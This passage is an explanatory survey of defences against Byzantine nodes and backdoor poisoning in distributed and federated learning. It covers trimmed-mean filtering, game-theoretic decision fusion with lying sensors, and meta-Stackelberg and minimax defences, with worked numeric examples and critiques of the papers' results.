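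### Filtering without a server

On a network without a server, each node has to filter its neighbours' messages itself. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, study this for models with a single parameter. In each round, a node discards up to F of the highest and up to F of the lowest values it receives, where F is the largest number of attackers the learner expects among any node's neighbours. The node averages the rest with its own value and then takes a step that reduces its own loss.

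Having many neighbours does not guarantee that nodes will agree. Suppose two groups of ten nodes are fully linked internally, and each node has one link to the other group. If one group has settled near 0 and the other near 1, then with F = 1 each node discards the one value it receives from the other group. The groups may never agree, even if every node is honest.

Sundaram and Gharesifard require the whole graph to be r-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If r = 2F + 1, each node can ignore 2F neighbours and at least one node's information can still reach all the others.

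This condition conflicts with Zhang and Zhu's advice to use few nodes. In network A each node has only two neighbours, and a filter with F = 1 may discard both. Of their four networks, only B meets the condition for F = 1.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only that the honest nodes' values converge to the range between the lowest and highest values they would choose alone. If three honest hospitals would choose 1, 2 and 9, the result can be anywhere from 1 to 9. Sundaram and Gharesifard also prove that no algorithm can both find the best solution whenever all nodes are honest and resist carefully designed attacks. An attacker can invent a loss function and follow the protocol, and an algorithm that always finds the best solution for honest nodes will then give the invented function the same weight as a real one.

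Rules designed for a server can also fail on a graph. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, tested the median, Krum and a related rule on a random network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes with differing data, and all three performed poorly. Each node applies the rule to a different set of neighbours, so the nodes may never agree, even without an attacker. The rules may also give some honest nodes more influence than others, which biases the model towards those nodes' data.

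Wu and colleagues propose a rule called iterative outlier scissor. A node computes a weighted average of the messages it has received and discards the one farthest from that average. It does this once for each Byzantine neighbour it expects to have, and never discards its own parameters. In the same test, this rule was the most accurate and kept disagreement low. To set the weights, the nodes need to know how many neighbours each of them has, and a Byzantine node can lie about this. Wu and colleagues suggest first mapping the network with a method that tolerates such lies.

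### Worst-case design as a game

A guarantee that holds whatever the Byzantine nodes do can be understood as the solution of a game in which the learner commits to a defence and the attacker then increases the learner's loss as much as it can. The attacker has no other aim and incurs no costs. In Zhang and Zhu's simplified game, setting the attack cost to zero gives the learner the same problem as robust training against every change within the attacker's budget.

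Giving the attacker costs or a different aim cannot raise the learner's loss at a Nash equilibrium above the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a worst-case defence limits the loss to M against any attack. The learner's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the equilibrium attack, so it does at least as well against that attack as the worst-case defence would, and its loss is at most M. But the equilibrium strategy may lose more than M if the attacker behaves differently, as in the two-hospital example when the learner misjudges the attacker's costs.

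Budgets and costs are also closely related. Zhou and colleagues protect a model against differences between training and test data by training it for the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the real one. By an earlier result, this problem is equivalent to one in which an imaginary attacker has no budget limit but incurs a cost of λ for each unit it moves an example, where λ depends on the distance permitted in the original problem. Each node can solve its part of this equivalent problem locally, and the server then uses norm-based screening against Byzantine nodes. In their tests on Spambase, the combination worked against both data differences and Byzantine nodes.

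### When honest nodes have separate goals

The defences so far assume that all honest nodes are learning the same model. In an electricity market, however, each group of producers has its own costs, which depend on the other groups' decisions. The honest nodes then search for an equilibrium among themselves while Byzantine nodes interfere.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games*, explain why this is harder than training a shared model. Nodes training a shared model can define their goal as minimising the total loss of the honest nodes alone. In a game, the honest nodes' costs depend on the Byzantine nodes' decisions, so leaving out the Byzantine nodes' costs does not remove those nodes' influence.

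In Liu and colleagues' method, each honest node calculates with its own estimates of the quantities that depend on other nodes' decisions. It updates these estimates with a trimmed mean of its neighbours' messages. If there may be up to b Byzantine nodes, it discards the b highest and b lowest values, so it needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours that send it messages for at least one value to remain. The nodes need to know b, but not how many Byzantine nodes there actually are or which ones they are.

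The nodes learn their costs only after making each decision, so Liu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the gap between the honest nodes' costs and what they would have been at the equilibrium. They prove that under certain conditions expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round approaches zero. The same holds for violations of shared limits, such as the capacity of a power line.

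One of their assumptions, strong monotonicity, ensures that only one equilibrium of the kind they seek exists. The earlier toy game with the constant s satisfies this assumption when s = ½ but not when s = 2, where it has three equilibria. Honest nodes in a game like the one with s = 2 might therefore prepare for different equilibria, even if they filtered out every false message.

The table matches each defence to the situation it suits.

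| Situation | Defence | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data, and links are easy to change | Few nodes, many links, equal numbers of neighbours | Each node trains on more data |
| Corrupted data, fixed links, ample clean data | More training examples | More time and memory; the attacker's budget must stay fixed |
| Corrupted data at a few nodes of a large network | Verification | Needs a well-chosen τ; corrupted nodes get worse |
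| Attack that begins or changes during training | Rejection | Needs a well-chosen ρ; can miss data corrupted earlier |
| False messages to a server | Median, trimmed mean or Krum, with nearest-neighbour mixing if data differ | Honest majority, and a larger one if data differ greatly |
| False messages on a network without a server | Local filtering or iterative outlier scissor | Many well-placed links and an estimate of the number of attackers |
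| Honest nodes with separate goals | Byzantine-resilient equilibrium seeking | At least 2b + 1 neighbours per node and a single equilibrium |

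## Combining reports from nodes that may lie

Medians and trimmed means limit how far a false report can move the result, but they don't identify who sent it. When the nodes answer a series of yes-or-no questions, a server can often do better by comparing each node's answers over the whole series to estimate which nodes are Byzantine. If it also knows how the Byzantine nodes distort their answers, it can use those answers as evidence too.

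*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) models this task as a game. Its main example is a network of radio devices looking for unused frequencies. Each device senses whether a frequency is busy and reports to a server, called the fusion centre, which makes the final decision. A dishonest device might report a free frequency as busy to keep it for itself.

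### The game

There are n nodes and m states, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For each state, every node makes its own decision, which is wrong with a small probability ε. An honest node reports its decision. A Byzantine node first flips it with probability p, so its report is wrong with probability

δ = ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p.

If ε is 0.1, a node that always flips is wrong 90 per cent of the time, and one that flips half the time is wrong 50 per cent of the time.

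The attacker chooses p for all the Byzantine nodes. The centre knows ε but not p. Its best decision rule depends on p, so it has to guess a value, q. Neither side sees the other's choice. The payoff is the probability that the centre gets a state wrong. The attacker wants to raise it and the centre wants to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

### Inferring the states and the liars together

Suppose five nodes report on four states, and the centre knows that exactly two of them are Byzantine and always flip.

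| Node | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A majority vote on each state gives 1, 0, 1, 1. But D and E contradict A and B every time. If D and E are the Byzantine nodes, their reports on the fourth state are evidence for 0. The states are then 1, 0, 1, 0, and the only mistake by an honest node is C's last report. The next best explanation is that A and B are Byzantine and the states are 0, 1, 0, 1, which requires three mistakes by C. When ε is 0.1, each additional mistake divides an explanation's likelihood by nine, so the first explanation is 81 times as likely as the second.

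The centre doesn't have to settle on one set of suspects. For each possible sequence of states, it adds up the probability of the reports over every possible set of Byzantine nodes, weighted by how likely that set is. It then picks the sequence with the highest total. If each node is Byzantine with probability α, independently of the others, the total is a product with one factor per node:

∏ᵢ [(1 − α)(1 − ε)^kᵢ ε^(m − kᵢ) + α(1 − δ)^kᵢ δ^(m − kᵢ)].

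Here kᵢ is the number of node i's reports that agree with the sequence. The first term in the brackets covers the case where node i is honest, and the second the case where it is Byzantine. The centre calculates δ from its guess q.

This product is not available if the centre knows the exact number of Byzantine nodes, because each node it identifies then makes the others less suspect. With 8 Byzantine nodes among 20, there are 125,970 possible sets to add up for every sequence. Abrardo and colleagues avoid listing them by dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves each of those only once. Let h₁ and b₁ be the probabilities of node 1's reports if it is honest and if it is Byzantine, and let F(r, k) be the total for the last r nodes when k of them are Byzantine. Then

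F(n, k) = b₁F(n − 1, k − 1) + h₁F(n − 1, k).

Either node 1 is Byzantine, which leaves k − 1 Byzantine nodes among the rest, or it is honest, which leaves k. The same step applies to node 2 and each node after it. Many branches lead to the same smaller totals, so the number of calculations falls to k(n − k + 1), which is 104 in this example.

The centre still has to compare all 2ᵐ sequences of states. There are 16 sequences when m is 4, 1,024 when m is 10, and more than a million when m is 20. Abrardo and colleagues therefore stopped their simulations at m = 10.

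### The attacker's dilemma

If 30 per cent of the nodes are Byzantine and always flip, a randomly chosen report is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. If the Byzantine 30 per cent flip only half the time, the probability falls to 0.22. If half of the nodes are Byzantine and always flip, it is 0.5, and a single report carries no information.

Over a long window, however, the centre can identify a node that always flips. The probability that an honest node is wrong in at least half of its reports falls from about 5 per cent when m is 4 to 0.16 per cent when m is 10, and a node that always flips is equally unlikely to be mistaken for an honest one. Once the centre has identified such a node, it can invert the reports, which are then as reliable as an honest node's. The centre can also identify a node that flips half the time, but it gains much less by doing so, because that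 node's reports are equally likely to be right or wrong whatever the state is, and inverting them recovers no information.

The table gives the resulting error rates for 20 nodes, six of them Byzantine, calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

| | Centre takes a majority vote | Centre knows which nodes are Byzantine and how often they flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always flip | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
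| Flip half the time | 0.11% | 0.01% |

If the centre takes a majority vote, lying nodes cause about 14 times as many errors by always flipping their reports as by flipping them half the time. But a fully informed centre makes about 25 times as many errors when they flip half the time as when they always flip. A real centre is somewhere between these extremes, and a longer window brings it closer to full information.

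### Where the equilibrium lies

Abrardo and colleagues simulated the game with 20 nodes and an honest error rate of 10 per cent. They let p and q take values from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran 50,000 trials for each value of p. They compared three cases, in which the centre knows the probability that each node is Byzantine, knows only that fewer than half are, or knows the exact number. The percentages in the table are error rates at equilibrium.

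| What the centre knows | Attack when m = 4 | Error | Attack when m = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each node is Byzantine with probability 0.3 | Always flip | 3.5% | Always flip | 3.3% |
| Each node is Byzantine with probability 0.4 | Always flip | 19.2% | Always flip | 18.7% |
| Each node is Byzantine with probability 0.45 | Always flip | 33.1% | Always flip | 33.2% |
| Fewer than 10 are Byzantine | Always flip | 2.1% | Always flip with probability 0.6, otherwise flip half the time | 0.068% |
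| Exactly 6 are Byzantine | Flip half the time | 0.038% | Flip half the time | 0.012% |
| Exactly 8 are Byzantine | Always flip with probability 0.82, otherwise flip half the time | 0.36% | Always flip with probability 0.08, otherwise flip half the time | 0.041% |
| Exactly 9 are Byzantine | Always flip | 5.5% | Always flip with probability 0.5, otherwise flip half the time | 0.16% |

When exactly eight nodes are Byzantine, the attacker nearly always tries to mislead the centre with a window of 4, but nearly always withholds information with a window of 10. When exactly six are Byzantine, withholding is already the better attack in the shorter window, because the centre can identify those nodes well enough even then.

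With eight nodes and m = 4, both sides play mixed strategies at equilibrium, and the equilibrium depends on only four of the simulated error rates.

| | Centre guesses q = 0.8 | Centre guesses q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip half the time | 0.31% | 0.63% |
| Always flip | 0.37% | 0.30% |

If the attacker has a 0.18 probability of flipping half the time and otherwise always flips, both guesses give an error rate of 0.36 per cent. The 2015 paper gives this value as 0.038 per cent, apparently a misprint. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) has the correct figure. It is a doctoral thesis from about 2016–17 that appeared online in November 2025, and much of it covers the same research as the 2015 paper.

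The centre's best guesses for the attacker's flipping probability are 0.8 and 0.9, although the attacker never uses either probability at this equilibrium. Both guesses are compromises between 0.5, at which the centre ignores suspected nodes, and 1, at which it inverts their reports with full confidence. At 0.8, the centre treats their reports as weaker evidence for the opposite answer. A centre that always guesses 0.8 never has an error rate above 0.37 per cent in this game, so choosing its guess at random hardly helps.

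A wrong guess about how the Byzantine nodes behave can make the error rate much higher, though. With exactly nine Byzantine nodes and m = 10, a centre that assumes they always flip gets 1.7 per cent of states wrong if they flip half the time, compared with 0.067 per cent if it had guessed correctly.

### When a longer window does not help

When each node is Byzantine independently, a longer window hardly lowers the error rate because of a symmetry between honest nodes and nodes that always flip their reports. If 12 of 20 nodes always flip, the reports look exactly as they would if every state were reversed and the other 8 nodes were flipping. Since α is below one half, the centre assigns a higher probability to 8 Byzantine nodes than to 12. It therefore picks the reversed sequence and gets nearly every state wrong, and more reports only increase its confidence in that sequence.

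The error rate should therefore be close to the probability that the Byzantine nodes outnumber the honest ones, plus half the probability of a tie. For α = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, the binomial distribution gives 3.3, 18.6 and 32.9 per cent. The simulated rates for m = 10 are 3.3, 18.7 and 33.2 per cent, so this symmetry accounts for almost all the remaining error.

A guarantee that fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine removes the ambiguity. The average number of Byzantine nodes is then 7.86, close to the average of 8 when α is 0.4, but the error rate for m = 4 falls from 19.2 to 2.1 per cent. A network operator may therefore gain more from making it hard to capture half the nodes than from collecting more reports.

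### Comparison with earlier rules

Earlier rules tried to identify Byzantine nodes and discard their reports. In hard isolation, the centre takes a provisional vote on every state, counts how often each node agrees with the results and drops nodes with low scores. Soft isolation, an earlier proposal by Abrardo and colleagues, replaces the count with a measure of how clearly the reports reveal each node's original decision. Kallas compared the two using four states and 100 nodes, 46 per cent of them Byzantine. Honest nodes were right 80 per cent of the time. The error rate at equilibrium was 19.8 per cent with hard isolation and 13.8 per cent with soft isolation.

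The attacker's best strategy against a majority vote or either form of isolation is to flip every decision. Abrardo and colleagues compared these rules' error rates under that attack with the optimum rule's error rate at its own equilibrium. These are the results for m = 10.

| | Majority vote | Hard isolation | Soft isolation | Optimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each node is Byzantine with probability 0.3 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
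| Fewer than 10 are Byzantine | 15.4% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.068% |
| Exactly 6 are Byzantine | 1.6% | 0.015% | 0.014% | 0.012% |
| Exactly 8 are Byzantine | 12.6% | 0.28% | 0.097% | 0.041% |
| Exactly 9 are Byzantine | 27.9% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 0.16% |

The optimum rule helps most when Byzantine nodes are numerous but sure to be a minority. With exactly nine, its error rate is about 23 times lower than that of soft isolation. With six, it can improve little on either form of isolation, because both already come close to the error rate of a centre that discards only the Byzantine nodes. Such a centre would have 14 honest reports per state and an error rate of about 0.01 per cent.

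### What the model assumes

The centre needs some information about the number of Byzantine nodes, as well as the honest error rate, which is the same for every node and both states. The simulations also cover only one network size and one error rate, so the equilibria are numerical findings for those cases.

Some of the differences between payoffs are small enough to be due to chance. Abrardo and colleagues describe flipping half the time as the attacker's best choice, whatever the centre guesses, when exactly six nodes are Byzantine. But in their results for m = 4, flipping 80 per cent of the time does slightly better against a guess of 0.5, with an error rate of 0.041 per cent instead of 0.038. That is 82 errors compared with 76 in 50,000 trials of four states each. The discrepancy does not change the value of the game, because the centre can guess 0.6 and limit the error rate to 0.038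 per cent.

A more serious restriction is that every Byzantine node flips with the same probability on every state, independently of the others. Nine Byzantine nodes could report honestly on nine states and all flip their decisions on the tenth. They would look almost as reliable as honest nodes, and a centre that trusted all nodes equally would in effect take a majority vote on the tenth state. Under this attack, that vote is wrong 28 per cent of the time. The error rate averaged over the window is then 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent at the equilibrium of the original game.

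Abrardo and colleagues suggest another way to strengthen the attacker by letting Byzantine nodes use their raw observations. The nodes could then flip their reports only in uncertain cases, where a false report is most likely to change the outcome.

### Longer windows and networks without a centre

*A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2017) replaces the comparison of all 2ᵐ sequences with a method whose computation grows only linearly with m. The centre starts with a probability that each node is Byzantine and uses it to weigh the reports and estimate each state. It then uses those estimates to update the probabilities, and repeats the process. When it uses a report to update a node's probability, it leaves that report out of its estimate of the state so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice in one step.

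This method is not guaranteed to reach the best answer, because the estimates depend on each other in loops, but its error rate in simulations was close to the optimum. In Kallas's test with 20 nodes and m = 10, running 100,000 trials took about 16 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for the optimum rule.

Using the faster method, Kallas also found when the attacker should switch from flipping every decision to flipping half of them at random. With an honest error rate of 15 per cent and 45 per cent of nodes Byzantine, flipping half becomes the better attack at about m = 10 if the states are independent. If each state depends on the one before, as when a busy frequency tends to stay busy, the switch comes only after m = 13. Kallas explains that flipping every decision preserves the pattern of the states, whereas flipping half at random disrupts it and makes the node easier to spot.

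These results seem to require that exactly nine of the 20 nodes are Byzantine, which is how Kallas describes the 45 per cent. If each node were instead Byzantine independently with probability 0.45, always flipping would cause an error rate of about 33 per cent at any window length, and the attacker would have no reason to change strategy.

Kallas also studies a network without a fusion centre, in which nodes average their measurements by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Honest measurements scatter around 1 or −1, depending on the state, and the sign of the average determines the decision. The attacker replaces some measurements with a false value of size Δ. Because the nodes take a plain average, a large enough Δ reverses the decision.

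As a defence, each node drops its own measurement if the size exceeds a threshold η. This works only because the attacker corrupts the measurement but not the node's behaviour. The attacker wants Δ as large as possible without exceeding η. The learner wants η just below Δ, but a very low threshold would remove too many honest measurements. The equilibrium is mixed. Its error rate is 1.8 per cent when each measurement is corrupted with probability 0.1, and 11 per cent when the probability is 0.2. Kallas assumes that the network stays connected after nodes drop out of the averaging.

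### A neural network as the fusion rule

In *Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks*, Kallas (2024) trained a neural network to estimate the states directly from the table of reports. The training data also include synchronised attacks, in which the Byzantine nodes all report the same invented sequence of states. Kallas reports an error rate of zero with m = 4 and each node Byzantine with probability 0.45, compared with 33.1 per cent for the optimum rule at equilibrium.

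The two figures must describe different games. Against nodes that always flip, no rule can tell a Byzantine majority from an honest one by the reports alone, so an error rate of about 33 per cent is unavoidable. The neural network's test data must therefore have posed an easier problem. The attacks may have been weaker, or the same nodes may have been Byzantine in the training and test data, since Kallas generated all the data together and then split it at random. In the second case, the network could learn which positions in the table to invert, which would not help against an attacker who captured different nodes.

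## Adapting the defence while a federated model trains

An attacker can train an attack in advance against a fixed defence. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Meta Stackelberg Game* with backdoor attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits. A backdoor makes a model misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, while its other predictions stay correct. When the server used Krum as its defence, a standard backdoor attack succeeded on 83 per cent of images with the trigger, and an attack trained against Krum succeeded on 99 per cent. Against a defence that combines clipping with random noise, training the attack raised the success rate from 43 to 90 per cent.

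A defence may have no single good setting, even against an attack that does not adapt. One common defence shortens every update that exceeds a length limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a limit of 0.2 kept accuracy at 63 per cent, but a backdoor succeeded almost every time. A limit of 0.05 reduced the backdoor's success rate to 44 per cent and accuracy to 36 per cent. A server that changes its settings during training might do better, but choosing them well requires modelling training as a game with many rounds.

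### Training as a Markov game

Li and colleagues treat each training round as one step of a Markov game, in which the players move repeatedly and what happens next depends only on the current state and the actions both sides take.

| Part of the game | In federated learning |
|---|---|
| State | The parameters of the global model |
| Server's action | A rule for combining updates, and a repair for the finished model, such as removing suspicious neurons |
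| Attacker's action | The false updates from all the clients it controls |
| Transition | The server combines the updates and takes a step, which produces the next global model |
| Reward | For the server, minus the repaired model's loss; for the attacker, minus the loss on its own objective |

Suppose the model has one parameter, w = 2, the loss is ½w² and the step size is 0.5. Two honest clients report slopes of 1.9 and 2.1, and a malicious one reports −7. If the server takes the mean, which is −1, w rises to 2.5 and the server's reward is about −3.1. If it takes the median, 1.9, w falls to 1.05 and the reward is about −0.55. The next round starts from the new w, so a bad choice also lowers the reward in later rounds.

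Each side tries to maximise its total reward over all the rounds, with later rewards counting somewhat less. A standard attack does as much immediate harm as it can, but an attacker who plans ahead may accept less damage now if that makes the model easier to spoil later.

The server applies the repair only to the final model or to a copy for a client who is leaving, so the repair does not affect the next round. Li and colleagues still include it in every round's reward, since clients may leave at any time.

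However, the server's reward measures only the loss on the clients' ordinary data, so a backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions intact does not lower the reward. In the experiments, the server also estimates its reward using simulated triggers, which are not part of the formal game.

### When the server does not know the type of attack

The attacker's type specifies the goal, method and settings of every malicious client. As in the earlier Bayesian model, the server has only a probability for each type, which it might estimate from the frequency of past attacks. The server commits to a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. In a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, this policy gives the server the highest average reward over all types, given each type's best response to it.

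Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, object that this policy stays the same throughout training, although the attacker's behaviour gradually reveals its type. In an invented example of what the server loses by keeping the policy fixed, half of all attackers plant backdoors and half try to ruin the whole model. The entries are the server's losses per round.

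| | Backdoor attacker | Attacker who ruins the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tight limit on updates | 1 | 4 |
| Loose limit on updates | 6 | 2 |

If the server must keep one limit for all ten rounds, it should choose the tight one, for an average loss of 25. If it can identify the attacker after one round and then loosen the limit where appropriate, it loses 10 against the backdoor attacker and 4 + 9 × 2 = 22 against the other, an average loss of 16.

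The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium builds this adjustment into the game. Let d be the parameters of the server's initial policy, aₖ the policy of an attacker of type k, and τ a record of the states and actions observed in training. From τ the server estimates the slope g(τ), the direction in which changing d would raise its reward fastest, and moves to

d′ = d + η·g(τ),

where η is the step size. The policies form a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium if

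- d maximises the server's reward from playing d′, averaged over types and records, and
- each aₖ maximises the reward of an attacker of type k against d′.

The server therefore looks for a policy that is a good starting point for adaptation, rather than one that is good on average. Pan and colleagues define the equilibrium more generally, letting the server choose the adjustment rule as well, but in practice they too fix the rule as one or more gradient steps.

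Attackers may try to mislead an adaptive server. In the example, the attacker who wants to ruin the model could spend the first round imitating a backdoor attacker, causing a loss of only 1. The server would then keep the tight limit, and the attacker would cause a loss of 4 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 37 instead of 22. The server's average loss would rise to 23.5, barely lower than without adaptation.

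Pan and colleagues' definition allows for such deception, because the attacker's policy affects τ and therefore d′. The algorithm, however, computes d′ first and holds it fixed while the simulated attacker learns, so the attacker never learns to influence the adjustment.

### Preparing in simulation and adjusting in training

Solving the game during training would take too long, so the server prepares in a simulation. It starts with a small sample of real data (100 digits or 200 photographs) and uses a generative model to produce enough similar images for ten simulated clients. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) assume in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* that the server is also given upper limits on the share of malicious clients and on how much the clients' data differ.

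The simulated attackers use reinforcement learning, trying different false updates and learning from the long-term results. The reasoning is that a defence that withstands these attackers should also withstand weaker ones with similar aims.

The server learns in the same way. Choosing every parameter of the global model would be far too complex, so in the 2024 version the server picks three numbers in each round: the length limit on updates, the share of extreme values that a trimmed mean discards, and the strength of the final repair. Its policy bases these numbers on the last two hidden layers of the model.

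One iteration of the preparation has five steps.

1. The server samples ten types of attack.
2. For each type, it adapts a copy of its current policy to the attack.
3. The simulated attacker learns a better response to the adapted copy.
4. The server estimates how to improve the adapted copy against the new attack.
5. It moves its original policy in the average direction of the ten improvements.

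After 100 iterations, the server starts the real training with the resulting policy and keeps adapting it for the first 50 rounds on the digits or the first 100 on the photographs. It can do this while it waits for the clients' updates, a wait that Pan and colleagues say typically lasts one to ten minutes per round. An attacker could exploit this schedule by behaving well until the adaptation ends. Li and colleagues' simulated attackers cannot plan this directly, because they see only the current model, not the round number.

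The server cannot test the model on the clients' data, so it also has to estimate its own reward. It does this using the generated images, along with approximate training images and triggers that it reconstructs from the clients' updates and the global model. Li and colleagues have the server blur the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but recovering images from updates still weakens a main reason for using federated learning.

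The preparation takes a lot of computing. Each of the 100 iterations simulates ten attacks, each lasting 200 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs. The totals are 200,000 and 500,000 simulated rounds, or 400 and 500 times as many as in the real training. Reconstructing a batch of 32 images takes up to 10,000 further optimisation steps. Li and colleagues ran everything on a machine with one 16-gigabyte graphics processor but do not report how long it took.

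### What the convergence theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a first-order ε-equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², using a number of samples per iteration proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples per iteration, or 64 times as many samples in total.

"First-order" means that the theorem concerns only slopes. At such a point, neither side's reward has a slope steeper than ε in any direction open to that side. A flat slope can mark a peak, a valley or a saddle. For instance, if the server's reward were d², its slope would be zero at d = 0, the worst possible choice.

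For the attacker, an extra assumption closes this gap. The attacker's reward must have a noticeable slope wherever the attacker could still do much better, so a flat slope means a nearly optimal attack. The assumption does not cover how the server's reward varies with the server's own parameters, so the theorem does not establish that the server's policy is the best available, or even the best among similar policies.

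As printed, this assumption can hold only if every attack has the same effect. Li and colleagues apply it to both sides' rewards as functions of the attacker's policy, and they assume elsewhere that one side's reward falls in proportion as the other's rises. At the attacker's best policy both slopes are zero, so the assumption would put both rewards at their maximum. But the server's reward is lowest there, because the attacker's is highest. This looks like a sign error that the proof would need to correct.

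The theorem also assumes that the attacker's and defender's rewards are strictly opposed. This fits an attacker who wants to ruin the whole model, but a backdoor attacker also wants the model to predict well on ordinary inputs, because a poor model attracts attention. The theorem guarantees only that some iteration reaches an ε-equilibrium, not necessarily the last. It covers a version of the algorithm that accounts for how changing the starting policy alters the adaptation step, whereas the experiments use Reptile, which needs less computation and omits this effect.

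Li and colleagues also bound how much worse the defence can perform against an attack that was absent from the simulation. The bound depends on the total variation distance between the new attack's possible training histories and those of the known attacks. This distance is 0 if each history has the same probability under both and 1 if no history can occur under both. Over many rounds, even small differences bring it close to 1. For example, a new attack might copy a known one except that in each round, with probability 1/20, it does something the known attack never does. The probability that it never deviates in 200 rounds is less than 1 in 25,000, so the distance is almost 1 and the bound allows the largest possible difference in reward.

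### Results against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The experiments use 100 clients, and the server selects ten in each round. For attacks that try to ruin the model, the main text lists ten malicious clients, but the appendix lists 20. Five malicious clients carry out most backdoor attacks, and 20 carry out a version that divides the trigger among them.

Li and colleagues first tested a simpler variant, meta-RL, which prepares only for attacks that do not learn. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds. The first number in each pair is the percentage accuracy on ordinary images, and the second is the percentage of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The combined defence uses FLTrust, which favours clients whose updates agree with one computed from the server's own data, and NeuroClip, which limits the activity of neurons in the finished model.

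| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| Ruin the model | 11 / 12 | 62 / 10 | 71 / 10 | 71 / 4 |
| Backdoor | 71 / 100 | 70 / 100 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 1 |
| Divided backdoor | 70 / 78 | 69 / 77 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| Ruin the model and divided backdoor | 11 / 18 | 64 / 73 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

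Meta-RL's advantage is greatest against the divided backdoor, alone or in combination. However, it was trained against each of these attacks separately, so these results only show how it handles attacks it had already seen. The figures for FLTrust with NeuroClip are identical to four decimal places with no attack and with the simple backdoor, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

Against an attacker who learns, meta-RL adapted slowly on the digits and failed to adapt on the photographs. The full meta-Stackelberg defence, which prepares for attackers who learn, did much better on both. The results below show the percentage of images with the trigger on which backdoor attacks succeeded, for the digits after 250 rounds.

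| Attack | Krum | Clipping and noise | Meta-Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 83 | 43 | 1 |
| Divided backdoor | 44 | 22 | 23 |
| Backdoor that learns | 99 | 90 | 21 |

The full defence prepares only for attackers that learn, so its preparation did not cover the two standard backdoors. It almost completely stopped one of them but did no better than clipping with noise against the other.

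Li and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks that were not used to prepare the defence. Accuracy on the digits was 86.9 and 87.2 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent under the familiar learning attack and 90.2 per cent for plain averaging with no attack. They find it interesting that the defence did better against unseen attacks, but one of the new attacks is a restricted version of the familiar one, with one adjustable number instead of three, so it should be weaker. The improvements are also less than one percentage point, and the experiments used fixed random seeds.

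Both stages of the defence are necessary. Under an attack meant to ruin the model, accuracy on the digits was 61 per cent with preparation alone, 41 per cent with adaptation alone and almost 90 per cent with both. On the photographs, preparation alone gave 13 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the simulation must differ considerably from the real system. Reducing the sample of real data from 100 digit images to 20 lowered the accuracy of the full defence from 90 to 69 per cent, because the smaller sample contained no examples of two of the ten digits.

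Backdoors remain difficult to defend against when the trigger or target class is unknown. If the server had no information about the trigger and reconstructed nothing from the updates, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. The defence's performance was unstable when the target class was unknown, because the policy was sometimes prepared for the wrong class.

The learning attackers in these tests trained against the server's starting policy before the first real round. The results therefore do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker that keeps learning while the server adapts.

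### A smaller game against backdoors

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) proposes FedBBA, a defence that needs no simulated training. In every round, FedBBA gives each client a weight based on how suspicious its current update looks and how it has behaved in the past.

To find suspicious updates, the server looks for a direction in which the updates have an unusual kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of their distances from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Wehbi and colleagues emphasise high values, which indicate a few outliers, but a large coordinated group produces a low value. If 2 of 40 updates sit at one point and the rest at another, the kurtosis is about 18, but with 12 of 40 it is about 1.8. To find a group that large, the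 server has to look for low kurtosis, which the algorithm also allows.

A clustering method then separates suspicious clients from the others. The server lowers the suspicious clients' reputations and raises the others', up to a cap. A client's initial reputation combines its record of correct behaviour with a measure of how much its updates vary. As printed, the formula adds this variation, so erratic clients would get better reputations, which is presumably unintended.

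The search takes little computation compared with training a neural network. After a standard reduction of the data, 40 updates need at most 40 dimensions, and by Wehbi and colleagues' formula each starting guess then takes at most about 64 million elementary operations.

### The attacker's best response

In the game, the attacker chooses the share ρ of poisoned examples at each malicious client, and the server chooses a sensitivity λ. A client with reputation R gets a weight proportional to

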